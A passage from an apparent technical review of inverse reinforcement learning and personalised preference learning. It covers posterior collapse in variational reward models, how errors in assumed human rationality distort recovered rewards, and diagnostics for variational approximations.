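QVIRL can learn from the raw screen images of Atari games, which current samplers cannot do. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values, scored 20.0 and 740, while AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658. QVIRL had the best log-likelihood for new expert actions of the methods compared, at −2.09 on Pong and −5.19 on Space Invaders. This comparison somewhat favours QVIRL because it averages its predictions over many possible Q-values, whereas the other methods use one set. Giving each game's six actions equal probability would score −1.79, which is better than QVIRL on both games, so even QVIRL's predictions were overconfident.

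AVRIL did well on the tasks Chan and van der Schaar designed it for. On intensive care records, it predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics with the highest accuracy and average precision of the methods compared. A new policy trained only on AVRIL's learned reward did almost as well as AVRIL's own policy, so the reward contained useful information. The reward for ventilating a patient also rose as blood oxygen fell below average, as one would hope. On the three control tasks, AVRIL matched the demonstrator's performance when given enough demonstrations.

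Chan and van der Schaar's evidence about AVRIL's uncertainty is a gridworld map showing that the standard deviation of the reward is high where the demonstrator rarely went. They had no sampler that could handle their larger tasks, and they did not compare the gridworld posterior with samples either. Because the map's colours are relative, the map shows where AVRIL is less certain about the reward, but it would look the same if every standard deviation were four times too small.

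## When the model ignores its latent variable

A variational model can have a gap of zero and still treat every demonstrator alike. This happens when the reward model stops using the latent variable z and predicts the same choices whatever z is. For a person with data D, the likelihood then cancels in Bayes' theorem:

p(z | D) = p(z) p(D | θ) / p(D | θ) = p(z).

When the reward model ignores z, the true posterior equals the prior. If the encoder also outputs the prior for everyone, q matches the true posterior, so the KL divergence is zero and the ELBO equals the log marginal likelihood. Researchers call this posterior collapse. The reward model has learned one average reward, and z carries no information about any individual.

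Suppose half of a chatbot's users prefer detailed answers and half prefer short ones. Each user chooses between the two kinds four times, with a 90% chance of picking the kind they prefer each time. One model gives the two types of user separate rewards. A collapsed model gives both types the average reward, so it assigns each option a probability of 50%.

| Average nats per user | Separate rewards | One average reward |
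|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | −1.94 | −2.77 |
| Gap with the exact posterior | 0 | 0 |
| Gap with a shared q | 2.88 | 0 |
| ELBO with a shared q | −4.82 | −2.77 |

With exact posteriors, both models have a gap of zero, so a tight bound does not prove that the model distinguishes between users. With a shared q, the collapsed model even has the higher ELBO.

Collapse can also happen with an exact E-step. If EM starts with the same reward for both types, every posterior equals the prior, and the M-step gives both types the same average reward again. This is a saddle point, and a small difference between the two rewards is enough for EM to leave it. If the two types start with a 51% and a 49% chance of choosing the detailed answer, one round of EM moves them to about 53% and 47%. But if each user had made only one choice, the difference would not grow, because both models would have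 the same likelihood.

### Variational preference learning

Collapse matters in practice for language models that adapt to individual users. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives each user a latent vector z. A language model turns every prompt and response into a list of numbers. An encoder takes several comparisons by one user and produces the mean and variance of a normal distribution q(z). The reward model scores a new response using a sample of z. The user's choice between two responses follows the Boltzmann model, with β absorbed into the reward.

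For one user, variational preference learning (VPL) maximises

E_q[ Σ ln p(chosen response preferred | z) ] − w KL(q(z)‖p(z)),

where the sum runs over the user's comparisons and the prior p(z) is a standard normal distribution. At w = 1 this is the ELBO. A smaller w makes it cheaper to move q away from the prior, but the objective may then exceed the log marginal likelihood.

Poddar and colleagues simulated users who each cared about one quality of a response, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two types of user and GPT-2 as the language model, VPL predicted 74.8% of new choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a single reward. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. When plotted, the values of z for the two-type data formed a separate cluster for each type. The single reward's accuracy was close to chance because they had removed comparisons on which all the types agreed.

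### The collapse of VPL and a remedy

In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) retested VPL with two newer language models. They counted a dimension of z as active if its mean varied noticeably between users. The table compares VPL with their own method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), on the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B.

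| | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single reward | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Accuracy, VPL | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Accuracy, SPL | 63.7% | 62.2% |
| Active dimensions, VPL | 91% | 0% |
| Active dimensions, SPL | 97% | 96% |

With four types, VPL collapsed completely and did no better than a single reward. With two types, 91% of the dimensions were active, yet VPL was still no more accurate than the single reward. An encoder can therefore produce different vectors for different users without improving the predictions. The single reward's 62.6% accuracy suggests that this version of the data included comparisons on which the types agreed, so the study is not an exact replication of the original.

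Kim and Kim propose two causes. Noisy feedback and the difficulty of compressing long texts make z unreliable during training, so the reward model learns to ignore it. The reward model also receives the full prompt and response, which may be enough to predict most choices without z. This second cause can only be a partial explanation, because the text does not show who is judging it. When two types disagree about the same pair of responses, no reward model can predict both types' choices without z.

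To find out what the encoder had learned, Kim and Kim reversed all of a user's choices and fed in the reversed choices as if they came from a new user. On a simple dataset about pets, Llama-3.1-8B had collapsed and gave the same mean and variance for both users. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B had not collapsed, and its mean changed sign while its variance stayed the same.

SPL trains the encoder to behave in this second way. It adds a loss,

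½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + ½η(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)),

where μ and ℓ are the mean and log variance for the real user, μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the reversed user, cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and η is a weight. The loss is smallest when the means point in opposite directions and the log variances in the same direction. SPL also passes samples from q through two learned transformations, which let q take shapes other than a normal distribution. The part of the encoder's output that flips under reversal controls how far these transformations shift a sample, and the part that stays the same controls how much they stretch it. Finally, z rescales the numbers that represent each response, instead of being one more input beside them.

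With four types and the larger model, the added loss alone left every dimension inactive and accuracy at 57.2%. The transformations alone gave 59.1%. Combining them with the added loss gave 62.1%, but so did combining them with the rescaling instead, so the more flexible q seems to have mattered most.

Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, also report collapse, in a version of VPL that keeps each user's data on that user's device. They attribute it to scarce data, which let the KL penalty outweigh the likelihood. Their evidence is a plot in which two kinds of user overlap, but the supposedly collapsed model still clearly outperformed single-reward methods for users in the training data, an advantage that disappeared for new users. Judged on helpfulness, its responses beat a baseline's 56%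 of the time for training users and 49% for new ones, compared with 47% to 48% for the single-reward methods. Their remedy replaces the standard normal prior with a mixture of other users' posteriors and pushes different kinds of user apart in the latent space. With this remedy, the model's responses beat the baseline's 65% of the time for training users and 63% for new ones.

There is less evidence from real users. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested VPL on people who had rated chatbots' answers, typically with a handful to a few dozen comparisons each. Using Llama-3.1-8B, VPL predicted 54.9% of choices on one dataset and 58.2% on another, while a reward model with no personal information predicted 68.3% and 64.3%. That model had much more training data, however, and the researchers did not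 check whether VPL had collapsed.

### Refining the latent for each user

The encoder's guess for a particular user can be poor even when the model has not collapsed, which is the amortisation gap described earlier. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, address this in a system that infers people's values from survey answers and uses them to steer a language model. They start from VPL, add SPL's loss on reversed answers, and then improve the encoder's mean μ₀ for each user with 100 gradient steps towards

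μ* = argmin [ prediction loss on the user's answers + (λ/2)‖μ − μ₀‖² ].

The second term keeps μ close to μ₀ when there are few answers to learn from. Training alternates between refining μ this way and updating the model that predicts answers from μ. The procedure resembles EM, but the refined μ* is a single point instead of a distribution, so the guarantee that EM never lowers the likelihood does not apply.

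Xu and colleagues compared predictions that used a person's own latent with predictions that used no personal information or another person's latent:

| Accuracy on unseen answers | Own latent | No personal information | Another person's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated food choices | 62.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| US opinions (PrimeX) | 63.2% | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| World Values Survey, UK and US | 78.9% | 72.7% | 70.2% |

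If the model had collapsed, the first and last columns would be equal, so the differences of 11.4, 2.0 and 8.7 points are good evidence that these latents contain information about individuals. The simulated result is close to the maximum, since random choices in the simulation limit accuracy to 66% even for a method that knows each person's tastes.

Xu and colleagues report no results without the 100 steps, so it is unknown how much the steps contributed. The steps could not fix a model that had already collapsed, because if predictions do not depend on μ, the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to μ is zero and μ stays at μ₀.

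### The bound, the optimisation or the likelihood

The likelihood itself can cause posterior collapse, as Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) show in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*. Most explanations attribute collapse to the KL term in the ELBO, which penalises q for moving away from the prior. Others attribute it to the optimisation, since the rest of the model gains little from using z if the encoder lags behind the true posterior early in training.

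Their argument is about linear models with normally distributed noise, and a variant of the thermostat example illustrates it. Suppose that people want different temperatures and that their wishes are normally distributed with variance v. Each person chooses one setting, with an error of variance 1/β, and the observed settings have a variance of 2. Up to a constant, the average log-likelihood is

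−½ ln(v + 1/β) − 1/(v + 1/β).

The maximum is at v = 2 − 1/β if that is positive, and at v = 0 otherwise. An analyst who assumes β = 1 finds that wishes have a variance of 1. One who assumes β = 1/3 attributes all the variation to error and concludes that everyone wants the same temperature. Even without a variational approximation, the exact posterior over each person's wish then equals the prior, and the gap is zero.

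Lucas and colleagues prove that the ELBO adds no local maxima of its own in such linear models. They also show that estimating the noise level along with everything else turns the collapsed solutions from local maxima into saddle points. (This would not help the thermostat analyst, because one setting per person reveals only the sum v + 1/β.)

Experiments with neural networks support part of this account. In a model of handwritten digits with 200 latent dimensions, 90% of the dimensions collapsed when the assumed noise variance was 10, 27% when it was 1, and 3% when it was 0.1. When the model learned the noise variance instead, 74% collapsed if the variance started at 10 and 27% if it started at 0.001, although the learned values were similar, at 1.32 and 1.21. This suggests that both the optimisation and the likelihood contribute to collapse.

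The theorem does not in general rule out the ELBO as the reason a model ignores its latent variable, because it assumes that q can match the posterior at the best solution. The chatbot users with a shared q are a counterexample, since the likelihood is higher with separate rewards but the ELBO is higher with the average one.

Identifying the cause in a particular case requires the likelihood and the ELBO of both a collapsed and a separated solution. Kim and Kim report neither, but their results suggest that the KL penalty is an unlikely cause. They used weights w between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, so even a q 1,000 nats from the prior would incur a penalty of at most 0.03. With two types of user, VPL collapsed at the smallest weight but not at one ten times larger. Once the reward model ignores z, even a tiny penalty can pull q to the prior because nothing opposes it, but this does not explain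 why the reward model began to ignore z.

Xu and colleagues' search for good training settings also suggests a problem with optimisation. Of 15 runs, nine ended with a validation loss between 0.03 and 0.05, and the six that collapsed ended between 0.49 and 0.52. No run ended in between, so training seems to settle into one of two distinct solutions.

### Latent preferences and latent rationality

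The latents in these studies describe what users prefer, and none of the studies compares them with how reliably users choose. The latents may still contain some information about reliability, because higher rationality and larger reward differences have the same effect on choices. Poddar and colleagues found that rewards for different values of z had very different scales. They replaced each option's reward with its average probability of being preferred to other options, which is always between 0 and 1. This reduces the effect of rationality but doesn't remove it, since reward differences of 1 and 4 still become preference probabilities of 73% and 98%.

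When β is the latent variable and multiplies a shared reward, the model cannot ignore it unless all the reward differences are zero. But the prior can collapse to a single value if the analyst estimates how much β varies between people, because that estimate can shrink to zero, as it did with the mean-field q in the previous section. The model then assigns everyone the same rationality, which distorts the reward ratios as described at the start.

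SPL's loss on reversed choices would need to change if the latent variable included rationality. If everyone shares the same reward, a careful person's reversed choices look careless. If each person has their own reward, the reversed choices look like those of an equally careful person with opposite wishes. Reversal doesn't produce an "opposite" rationality in either case, so the loss should not push the part of the latent variable that represents rationality (β) to change sign.

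Exchanging people's latents, as Xu and colleagues did, remains a useful test, but accuracy is the wrong measure for it. Every β above zero makes the better option more likely, so replacing β = 4 with β = 1 changes the predicted probabilities but never which option the model predicts. For a person with β = 4 and a reward difference of 1, accuracy is 98.2% with either value, while the average log-probability of a choice is −0.09 when the model uses β = 4 and −0.33 when it uses β = 1.

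## What errors about rationality do to recovered rewards and policies

If an analyst assumes the wrong level of rationality for a demonstrator, the error carries over into the reward estimate. The consequences depend mainly on whether the error is the same for every choice and every person.

### Errors of scale and errors of ratio

Suppose a driver makes two kinds of choice. On a familiar road, the fast lane has a reward 1 higher than the slow lane, and the driver has β = 4. On an unfamiliar road, passing cyclists at a wide distance has a reward 2 higher than passing them closely, but the driver has β = 1. The log-odds are therefore 4 for speed and 2 for distance, and the analyst divides them by the assumed β to estimate the reward differences.

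| Assumed β (familiar road, unfamiliar road) | Inferred value of speed | Inferred value of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 (correct) | 1 | 2 |
| 8 and 2 (both twice too high) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 (one common value) | 2 | 1 |

The second row has an error of scale. Both values are half of what they should be, but the plans that maximise expected return stay the same. In the third row, the ratio between the values is wrong. A machine with this reward would still choose the fast lane on the first road and the wide distance on the second. On a third road, where the fast lane passes close to the cyclists, it would choose the fast lane even though that option is worse by 1 under the true reward. The same error arises if a careful driver supplies all the choices about speed and a careless driver supplies all the choices about distance.

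*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves general versions of both results for unlimited data and unrestricted rewards. When the analyst uses the Boltzmann model, a wrong β is the only error about behaviour that still leaves all policies ranked correctly. If only the optimal policy has to be right, it is enough that the demonstrator chooses the best action most often in every state. A driver whose β varies between roads meets this weaker condition, so the analyst recovers the right optimal policy but may rank other policies wrongly.

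In EM, an error about one person's rationality changes the estimate of the shared reward. In the thermostat example, exact EM gave the fourth person about 0.18 times the weight of each of the others, and the estimate was 0.23. If the analyst instead gave this person four times the weight of each of the others, the estimate would be 2.29.

### Rationality set too high or too low

A uniform error in β is harmless only if the analyst lets the reward take any size, and a prior or a fixed list of candidate rewards restricts it. Suppose the analyst knows that one of two options, A or B, has a reward 1 higher than the other, considers both cases equally likely, and sees one choice. The table shows the average loss, where the loss is minus the log of the probability the analyst then gives the true reward.

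| | Analyst assumes β = 1 | Analyst assumes β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True β = 1 | 0.58 | 1.09 |
| True β = 4 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

A person with β = 1 picks the worse option 27% of the time, and when that happens, an analyst who assumes β = 4 becomes 98% sure of the wrong reward. Overestimating rationality here is worse than ignoring the choice, which would lose 0.69 nats. An analyst who assumes β = 1 when it is really 4 learns too slowly, and needs four consistent choices to become as confident as one choice would justify.

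The error can also change the plan. If the analyst starts out 90% sure that B is better and the person picks A, the probability that A is better rises to 86% under β = 4 but only to 23% under β = 1.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, reports the same asymmetry in simulated gridworlds with 1,000 candidate rewards. A learner that assumed the default β = 1 did much worse than one given the true β when the simulated person was noisier than the default, but only slightly worse when the person was less noisy. The researchers also estimated β beforehand by asking the simulated person to pursue four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each. Because those rewards were known, β could be separated from their scale. A learner using this estimate did almost as well as one given the true β.

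They also argue that if the demonstrator is perfect, the true reward remains a best fit whatever β the analyst assumes. Their proof leaves out the normalising sum. With the sum included, doubling the true reward would fit a perfect demonstrator's data even better, and the data would not show how much better the chosen options were. Setting β too low is therefore the safer error, but it can still distort the ratios between rewards.

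### A separate β for each type of feedback

A person may be good at comparing two routes but bad at steering a robot along one. Ghosal and colleagues therefore fit β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which the person decides when to halt the robot. They also let the learner choose which type of feedback to request.

The best type of feedback to request depended on rationality even when β was the same for all three types. At high β, demonstrations gave the most information because they select one path among many. At low β, comparisons gave more, because the learner can choose two paths that are informative to compare, while a nearly random demonstration is likely to follow a path from which little can be learned about the reward.

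In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. A learner that assumed 1 for all three requested the wrong type of feedback, and using the correct β to choose the type improved the result considerably. In a second simulation, the assumed β was too high for all three types, and using the correct β mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing the type. A study with seven people gave similar results. They controlled a robot through a deliberately slippery interface, and fitting β improved the rewards learned from their demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. The gain from fitting β was especially large when the learner could choose between the two types.

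A fitted β also improved the rewards learned from simulated people who were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, although the Boltzmann model does not describe these systematic errors. It did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because the best-fitting β differed from one reward to another, so a value fitted to known rewards did not carry over to unknown ones. For extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour well, but it did so about equally well with every candidate reward, so the close fit did not show which reward was correct.

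### What irrational behaviour can reveal

Treating a systematic bias as noise can discard information. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and Boltzmann noise. It computed the exact posterior over 64 possible rewards in 20 small random environments, using the correct model of each bias. For every kind except the one that exaggerates losses relative to gains, some strength of the bias led to better inference than perfect rationality did.

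In a simulated driving task, the driver can merge between two cars or overtake by leaving the road. The planning horizon is the number of steps the driver looks ahead. There are four possible rewards, so an observer can learn at most ln 4, or 1.386 nats, about the driver's reward.

| Planning horizon | Information about the reward (nats) | Similarity of estimated and true weights | Normalised return of the resulting plan |
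|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of seven steps, the driver merges whatever the reward is, and the observer learns almost nothing. With three steps, a driver who cares enough about speed overtakes and the others merge. The information gained is close to ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the value of one evenly balanced yes-or-no answer. (The last two columns come from a second, approximate method that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood.)

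An analyst benefits from a person's bias only by knowing about it. When Chan and colleagues used a Boltzmann model with β = 10 to infer rewards from biased people's behaviour, the posterior could be worse than the prior. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is out of sight. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice implies that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one. Models with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or with the wrong form of short-sightedness, often worked much better than the Boltzmann model.

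These comparisons fix β at 10. Averaging over β could have allowed for the walk being a mistake and left the reward uncertain. That would limit the error, but it would not recover what the person's short-sightedness could have revealed.

### When small modelling errors cause large reward errors

No model of behaviour is exactly right, so it would help to know how much reward error a given modelling error can cause. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question.

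In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles, a small error in the assumed model of behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence, and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data, but for whom the analyst's squared reward error exceeds half its largest possible value. The proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the observed actions. These intervals contain almost no probability, so the KL divergence stays small, but they determine which reward fits best. Real people are unlikely to deviate from a model at exactly the points an analyst happens to observe.

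The encouraging result needs an assumption about curvature. As a function of the reward parameter θ, the logarithm of every action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least c. Then

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence from the true behaviour to the model.

Since the left side is a squared error, dividing the divergence by four halves the bound on the error itself.

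The bound can be very weak if c is small. For a choice between two options in the Boltzmann model, the curvature with respect to the reward difference is β²p(1−p), where p is the probability of the better option. At β = 4, this is 0.28 for a difference of 1 but 0.0001 for a difference of 3. An analyst who considers differences up to 3 has to use the smaller figure. A divergence of 0.01 nats then gives a bound of about 200 on the squared error, which is too large to exclude any difference in that range.

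In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the reward error shrank steadily as the assumed model of the person improved. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the environment works or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, trained a policy to imitate them, and moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play to this imitation policy. The estimate of the landing pad's position improved along the way, and no small modelling error caused a large reward error. However, each experiment estimated only a single number, and rewards with many weights are more likely to have directions in which the likelihood is nearly flat.

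Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that squared distance is the wrong measure. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together even though they rank all policies in opposite orders, and a reward can be far from its hundredfold multiple even though both rank all policies identically. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. By this measure, a wrong β causes no error, but an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can cause an error of at least 0.5.

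Potential shaping explains the result for the discount factor. Suppose the true factor is 0.91 and the analyst assumes 0.90. The analyst cannot rule out from the data that the recovered reward contains an extra term, 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Under the true factor, the harmless term is 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the analyst's version includes a false penalty of 0.01Φ(s′) for entering s′. If Φ(s′) is 1,000, the penalty is 10.

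Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious. A demonstrator with log-odds of 0.02 picks the better option 50.5% of the time. If the analyst records 49.5%, they will infer the opposite preference. This matters most for demonstrators with a low β, whose choices may be close to random even when the options differ greatly in reward.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, while the encouraging bound is an average that depends on the curvature assumption, so the two papers do not contradict each other. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards may remove some of the worst cases, provided the true reward stays in the set.

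### Estimating each demonstrator's precision and bias

A low estimated β can mean that the model lacks the right reward, rather than that the person is careless. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a low β as a sign of this problem. If a person pushes a robot arm closer to the table, but none of the candidate rewards includes distance from the table, every candidate explains the push badly and the inferred β is low. The robot can then give the push little weight instead of learning a wrong reward from it. In EM, the same low β would nearly remove this person from the shared estimate, although the push was deliberate. This check can fail, because a sufficiently rich set of candidates may contain a wrong reward that fits a few pushes well.

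*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, by Beliaev and Pedarsani, gives unusual wishes a parameter of their own. In their method, IRLEED, demonstrator i acts on the reward weights θ + εᵢ with precision βᵢ, where εᵢ is a personal bias. The maximum-likelihood gradient for the shared weights is

Σᵢ βᵢ (features in i's demonstrations − features the model predicts for i),

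so an error in one person's βᵢ again changes everyone's θ.

The likelihood depends only on the products βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), which leaves θ undetermined. Suppose that for one feature these products are 4 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Ana and Ben may share a weight of 1, with no biases and precisions of 4 and 1. They may instead share a weight of 2.5, with biases of 1.5 and −1.5 and a precision of 1 each. The likelihood is the same in both cases. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only maximum and that they cannot guarantee recovering it. Which explanation the method returns depends on their fitting choices. In their gridworld they fit θ first and then the other parameters, and repeat this once. In larger tasks they penalise large biases.

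The gridworld tests of IRLEED simulated five demonstrators under 121 combinations of precision and bias, with 100 runs per combination. IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more reward on average than those of maximum-entropy IRL, which treats all demonstrations alike. The advantage was largest when demonstrators were precise but biased. On Lunar Lander, with imprecise and biased demonstrators, IRLEED reached 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.68 times for IQ-Learn. On two Atari games, with simulated and human demonstrations combined, it beat IQ-Learn by 17%. The recovered rewards were examined only in the gridworld.

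### Setting β for each comparison

Some methods for language models let β depend on the question or the answer. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns a temperature, the inverse of β, for each group of people with similar values. The reward in this model also depends on the group, so choices alone cannot separate a group's temperature from the size of its rewards.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues use a language model as a judge to estimate the probability that the preferred answer in each comparison reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The comparison's β is near 0 when this probability is high and near 1 when it is low.

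The method was tested with training data in which three out of four labels favoured the biased answer. On a dataset covering 29 biases, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training, 67.6% after training with the varying β, and about 1.7% after training with any fixed β.

Assuming the same rationality β for every label can make the biased answer appear better than the correct one. Suppose one of four labels picks the correct answer and three pick the biased one, and let d be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one. With the same β for all four labels, the best fit is d = −(ln 3)/β, which is negative for every positive β. If the label for the correct answer has β = 0.9 and the other three have β = 0.1, the best fit is d = 1.68. The best fit is positive whenever the first β is more than three times the second.

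This reversal is possible only because β depends on which answer the person chose. With d = 1.68, the formula gives the correct answer a probability of 82% and the biased one 46%, which add up to more than 100%. The method therefore weights labels by the judge's assessment of them rather than modelling how people choose, and its results depend on that assessment. Relative to a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

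The study used no human annotators, so it does not show how well a judge can tell a real person's bias from an unusual preference. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

### When good imitation is enough

Many users of IRL only want a machine that behaves at least as well as the demonstrators. They can argue that errors in the reward do not matter if the resulting policy is good, and the driving task provides evidence for this. The weights estimated from the driver with the longest horizon had a similarity of only 0.350 to the true weights, but the resulting plan had a normalised return of 0.856.

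Some methods do well without estimating what people want. The method in *Imitating the Imperfect* learns to score how likely each action is to have come from an optimal policy, and trains an agent to maximise that score. Even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions came from the optimal policy, the agent performed about as well as agents trained only on optimal demonstrations. An expert had to label only a few actions.

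The reply holds as long as the machine faces the same task as the demonstrators, even from new starting positions, because a policy that is optimal from every state is optimal wherever the machine starts. It does not extend to new dynamics, new combinations of choices or most kinds of risk-averse planning.

When the dynamics change, the best policy may depend on how the demonstrator would rank actions that were never the best before. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a demonstrator who is still learning and whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. In general, this behaviour reveals only the preferred action in each state. If a closed road makes that action impossible, the demonstrations do not show which alternative is next best. To bound the error in the whole reward, the paper has to assume that behaviour is close to the Boltzmann model.

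In the driving example at the start of this section, the error arises from new combinations of choices. No test on the two observed roads would reveal it, because the reward with the wrong ratio reproduces the driver's choices on both. Hong and colleagues give a related reason for measuring error in the reward instead of in performance. Someone could construct an environment that turns almost any small error in the reward into a large loss, so no general bound on performance is possible without knowing the new environment.

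Risk-averse planning can fail even when the ratios between inferred rewards are all correct. Suppose a planner values an uncertain reward R at −ln E[exp(−R)], a common formula that penalises risk, and chooses between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. The gamble is worth 0.64, so the planner takes the certain reward. If the analyst overestimated β by a factor of four, all the inferred rewards are a quarter of their true size. The certain reward is then worth 0.25 and the gamble 0.31, so the planner takes the gamble. A planner that maximised expected reward would gamble in both cases.

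## Measuring and reducing the gap

An analyst who fits a reward by variational inference sees the ELBO but not the log-likelihood. In the thermostat example, the shared q gives an estimate of 1.00 and an ELBO of −9.58. The analyst cannot tell from these two numbers that the gap is 1.05 nats, or that the likelihood is higher at 0.23 than at 1.00. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) points out that there is no ELBO value above which q becomes trustworthy. A higher ELBO at the same θ means a smaller gap, but if θ has changed too, the ELBO may be higher because the model fits the demonstrations better.

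To detect bias in θ, the analyst has to measure the gap at several values of θ and see how it changes. This is easy if each demonstrator has a single β, because a grid over β gives the likelihood almost exactly. Higher-dimensional latent variables require the methods below.

### Upper and lower bounds on the likelihood

The marginal likelihood p(τ | θ) is the average of the ratio p(τ, β | θ)/q(β) over draws of β from q, whatever q is. If the average is estimated from a few draws, the logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality, and the chance that it exceeds the true log-likelihood by 3 nats or more is below 5%.

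Annealed importance sampling gets closer to the true value by moving each draw of β gradually from the prior to the posterior through intermediate distributions proportional to p(β) p(τ | θ, β)ᵘ, with u rising from 0 to 1. Each time u rises by a small amount δ, the program multiplies the draw's weight by p(τ | θ, β)^δ and then moves β with a sampling step suited to the new distribution. The final weight is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood, so its logarithm is again on average a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

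*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) shows that running the procedure backwards gives an upper bound on log p(τ | θ). The backward run estimates 1/p(τ | θ). The logarithm of that estimate is too low on average, so changing its sign gives an overestimate of log p(τ | θ). But the backward run has to start from an exact posterior draw, which the analyst normally lacks. Simulated data provide one, because if the program draws β from the prior and then simulates a demonstrator with it, that β is an exact draw from the posterior given the simulated behaviour.

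For one bad choice in the two-group population, the log-likelihood is −1.35. A single step from prior to posterior gives average lower and upper bounds of −2.36 and −0.81, and two steps give −1.79 and −1.02. With ten equal steps the bounds are 0.15 nats apart, if the sampling between steps is perfect. Subtracting the ELBO from the lower and upper bounds gives, on average, an underestimate and an overestimate of the gap.

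Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, suggest a way to extend the check to real data. The analyst fits the model to the real data, simulates new data from the fitted parameters, measures the error on the simulated data, and confirms that the sampler behaves similarly on both datasets.

### The Pareto k diagnostic

Yao and colleagues use the same ratios to judge q on real data, without an upper bound. If q equals the posterior, all the ratios are equal. If q is too narrow, a few rare draws have very large ratios. Their diagnostic fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest ratios (95 for 1,000 draws) and reports its shape parameter k, which is higher when the tail is heavier. They consider q close to the posterior if k is below 0.5, imperfect but useful up to 0.7, and unreliable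 above that. The unknown likelihood multiplies every ratio by the same constant, so it does not affect k.

For two normally distributed unknowns and a mean-field q, the theoretical k equals the absolute value of their correlation. On the ridge between reward size and rationality, k is 0.99, which is a clear warning. With a correlation of 0.6, q passes the check even though its standard deviations are 20% too small.

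The value of k alone does not show whether the reward estimate is right. In the thermostat example at θ = 1.00, the shared q has a theoretical k of at most 0.40 for each of the four people, so it passes easily, yet it moved the estimate from 0.23 to 1.00. The separate log-normal distributions produce exactly the right estimate, but their theoretical k is 1, the worst possible value, because they give too little probability to values of β very close to zero.

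The statistic k measures how well reweighting can correct q. Weighting draws from the shared q by their ratios recovers each person's correct posterior mean, and with those means EM goes to 0.23. Yao and colleagues recommend this reweighting when k is low, after smoothing the largest ratios to reduce their variance. A low k therefore supports reweighting the draws from q rather than using them unweighted.

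Reweighting cannot repair a q that has dropped one of two explanations. If q covers only the possibility that the fourth thermostat user is careless, no draw represents a careful person with unusual wishes. The ratios all look alike, so k is low and does not reveal the omission. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), a study of distances to exploding stars, did not find the k diagnostic effective for judging distance estimates, and cites evidence that it deteriorates as the number of parameters grows.

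### Simulation-based calibration

Another approach is to test the whole procedure on demonstrators whose rewards are known:

1. Draw a reward and a rationality for each demonstrator from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations from them.
3. Run the variational method on the simulated demonstrations.
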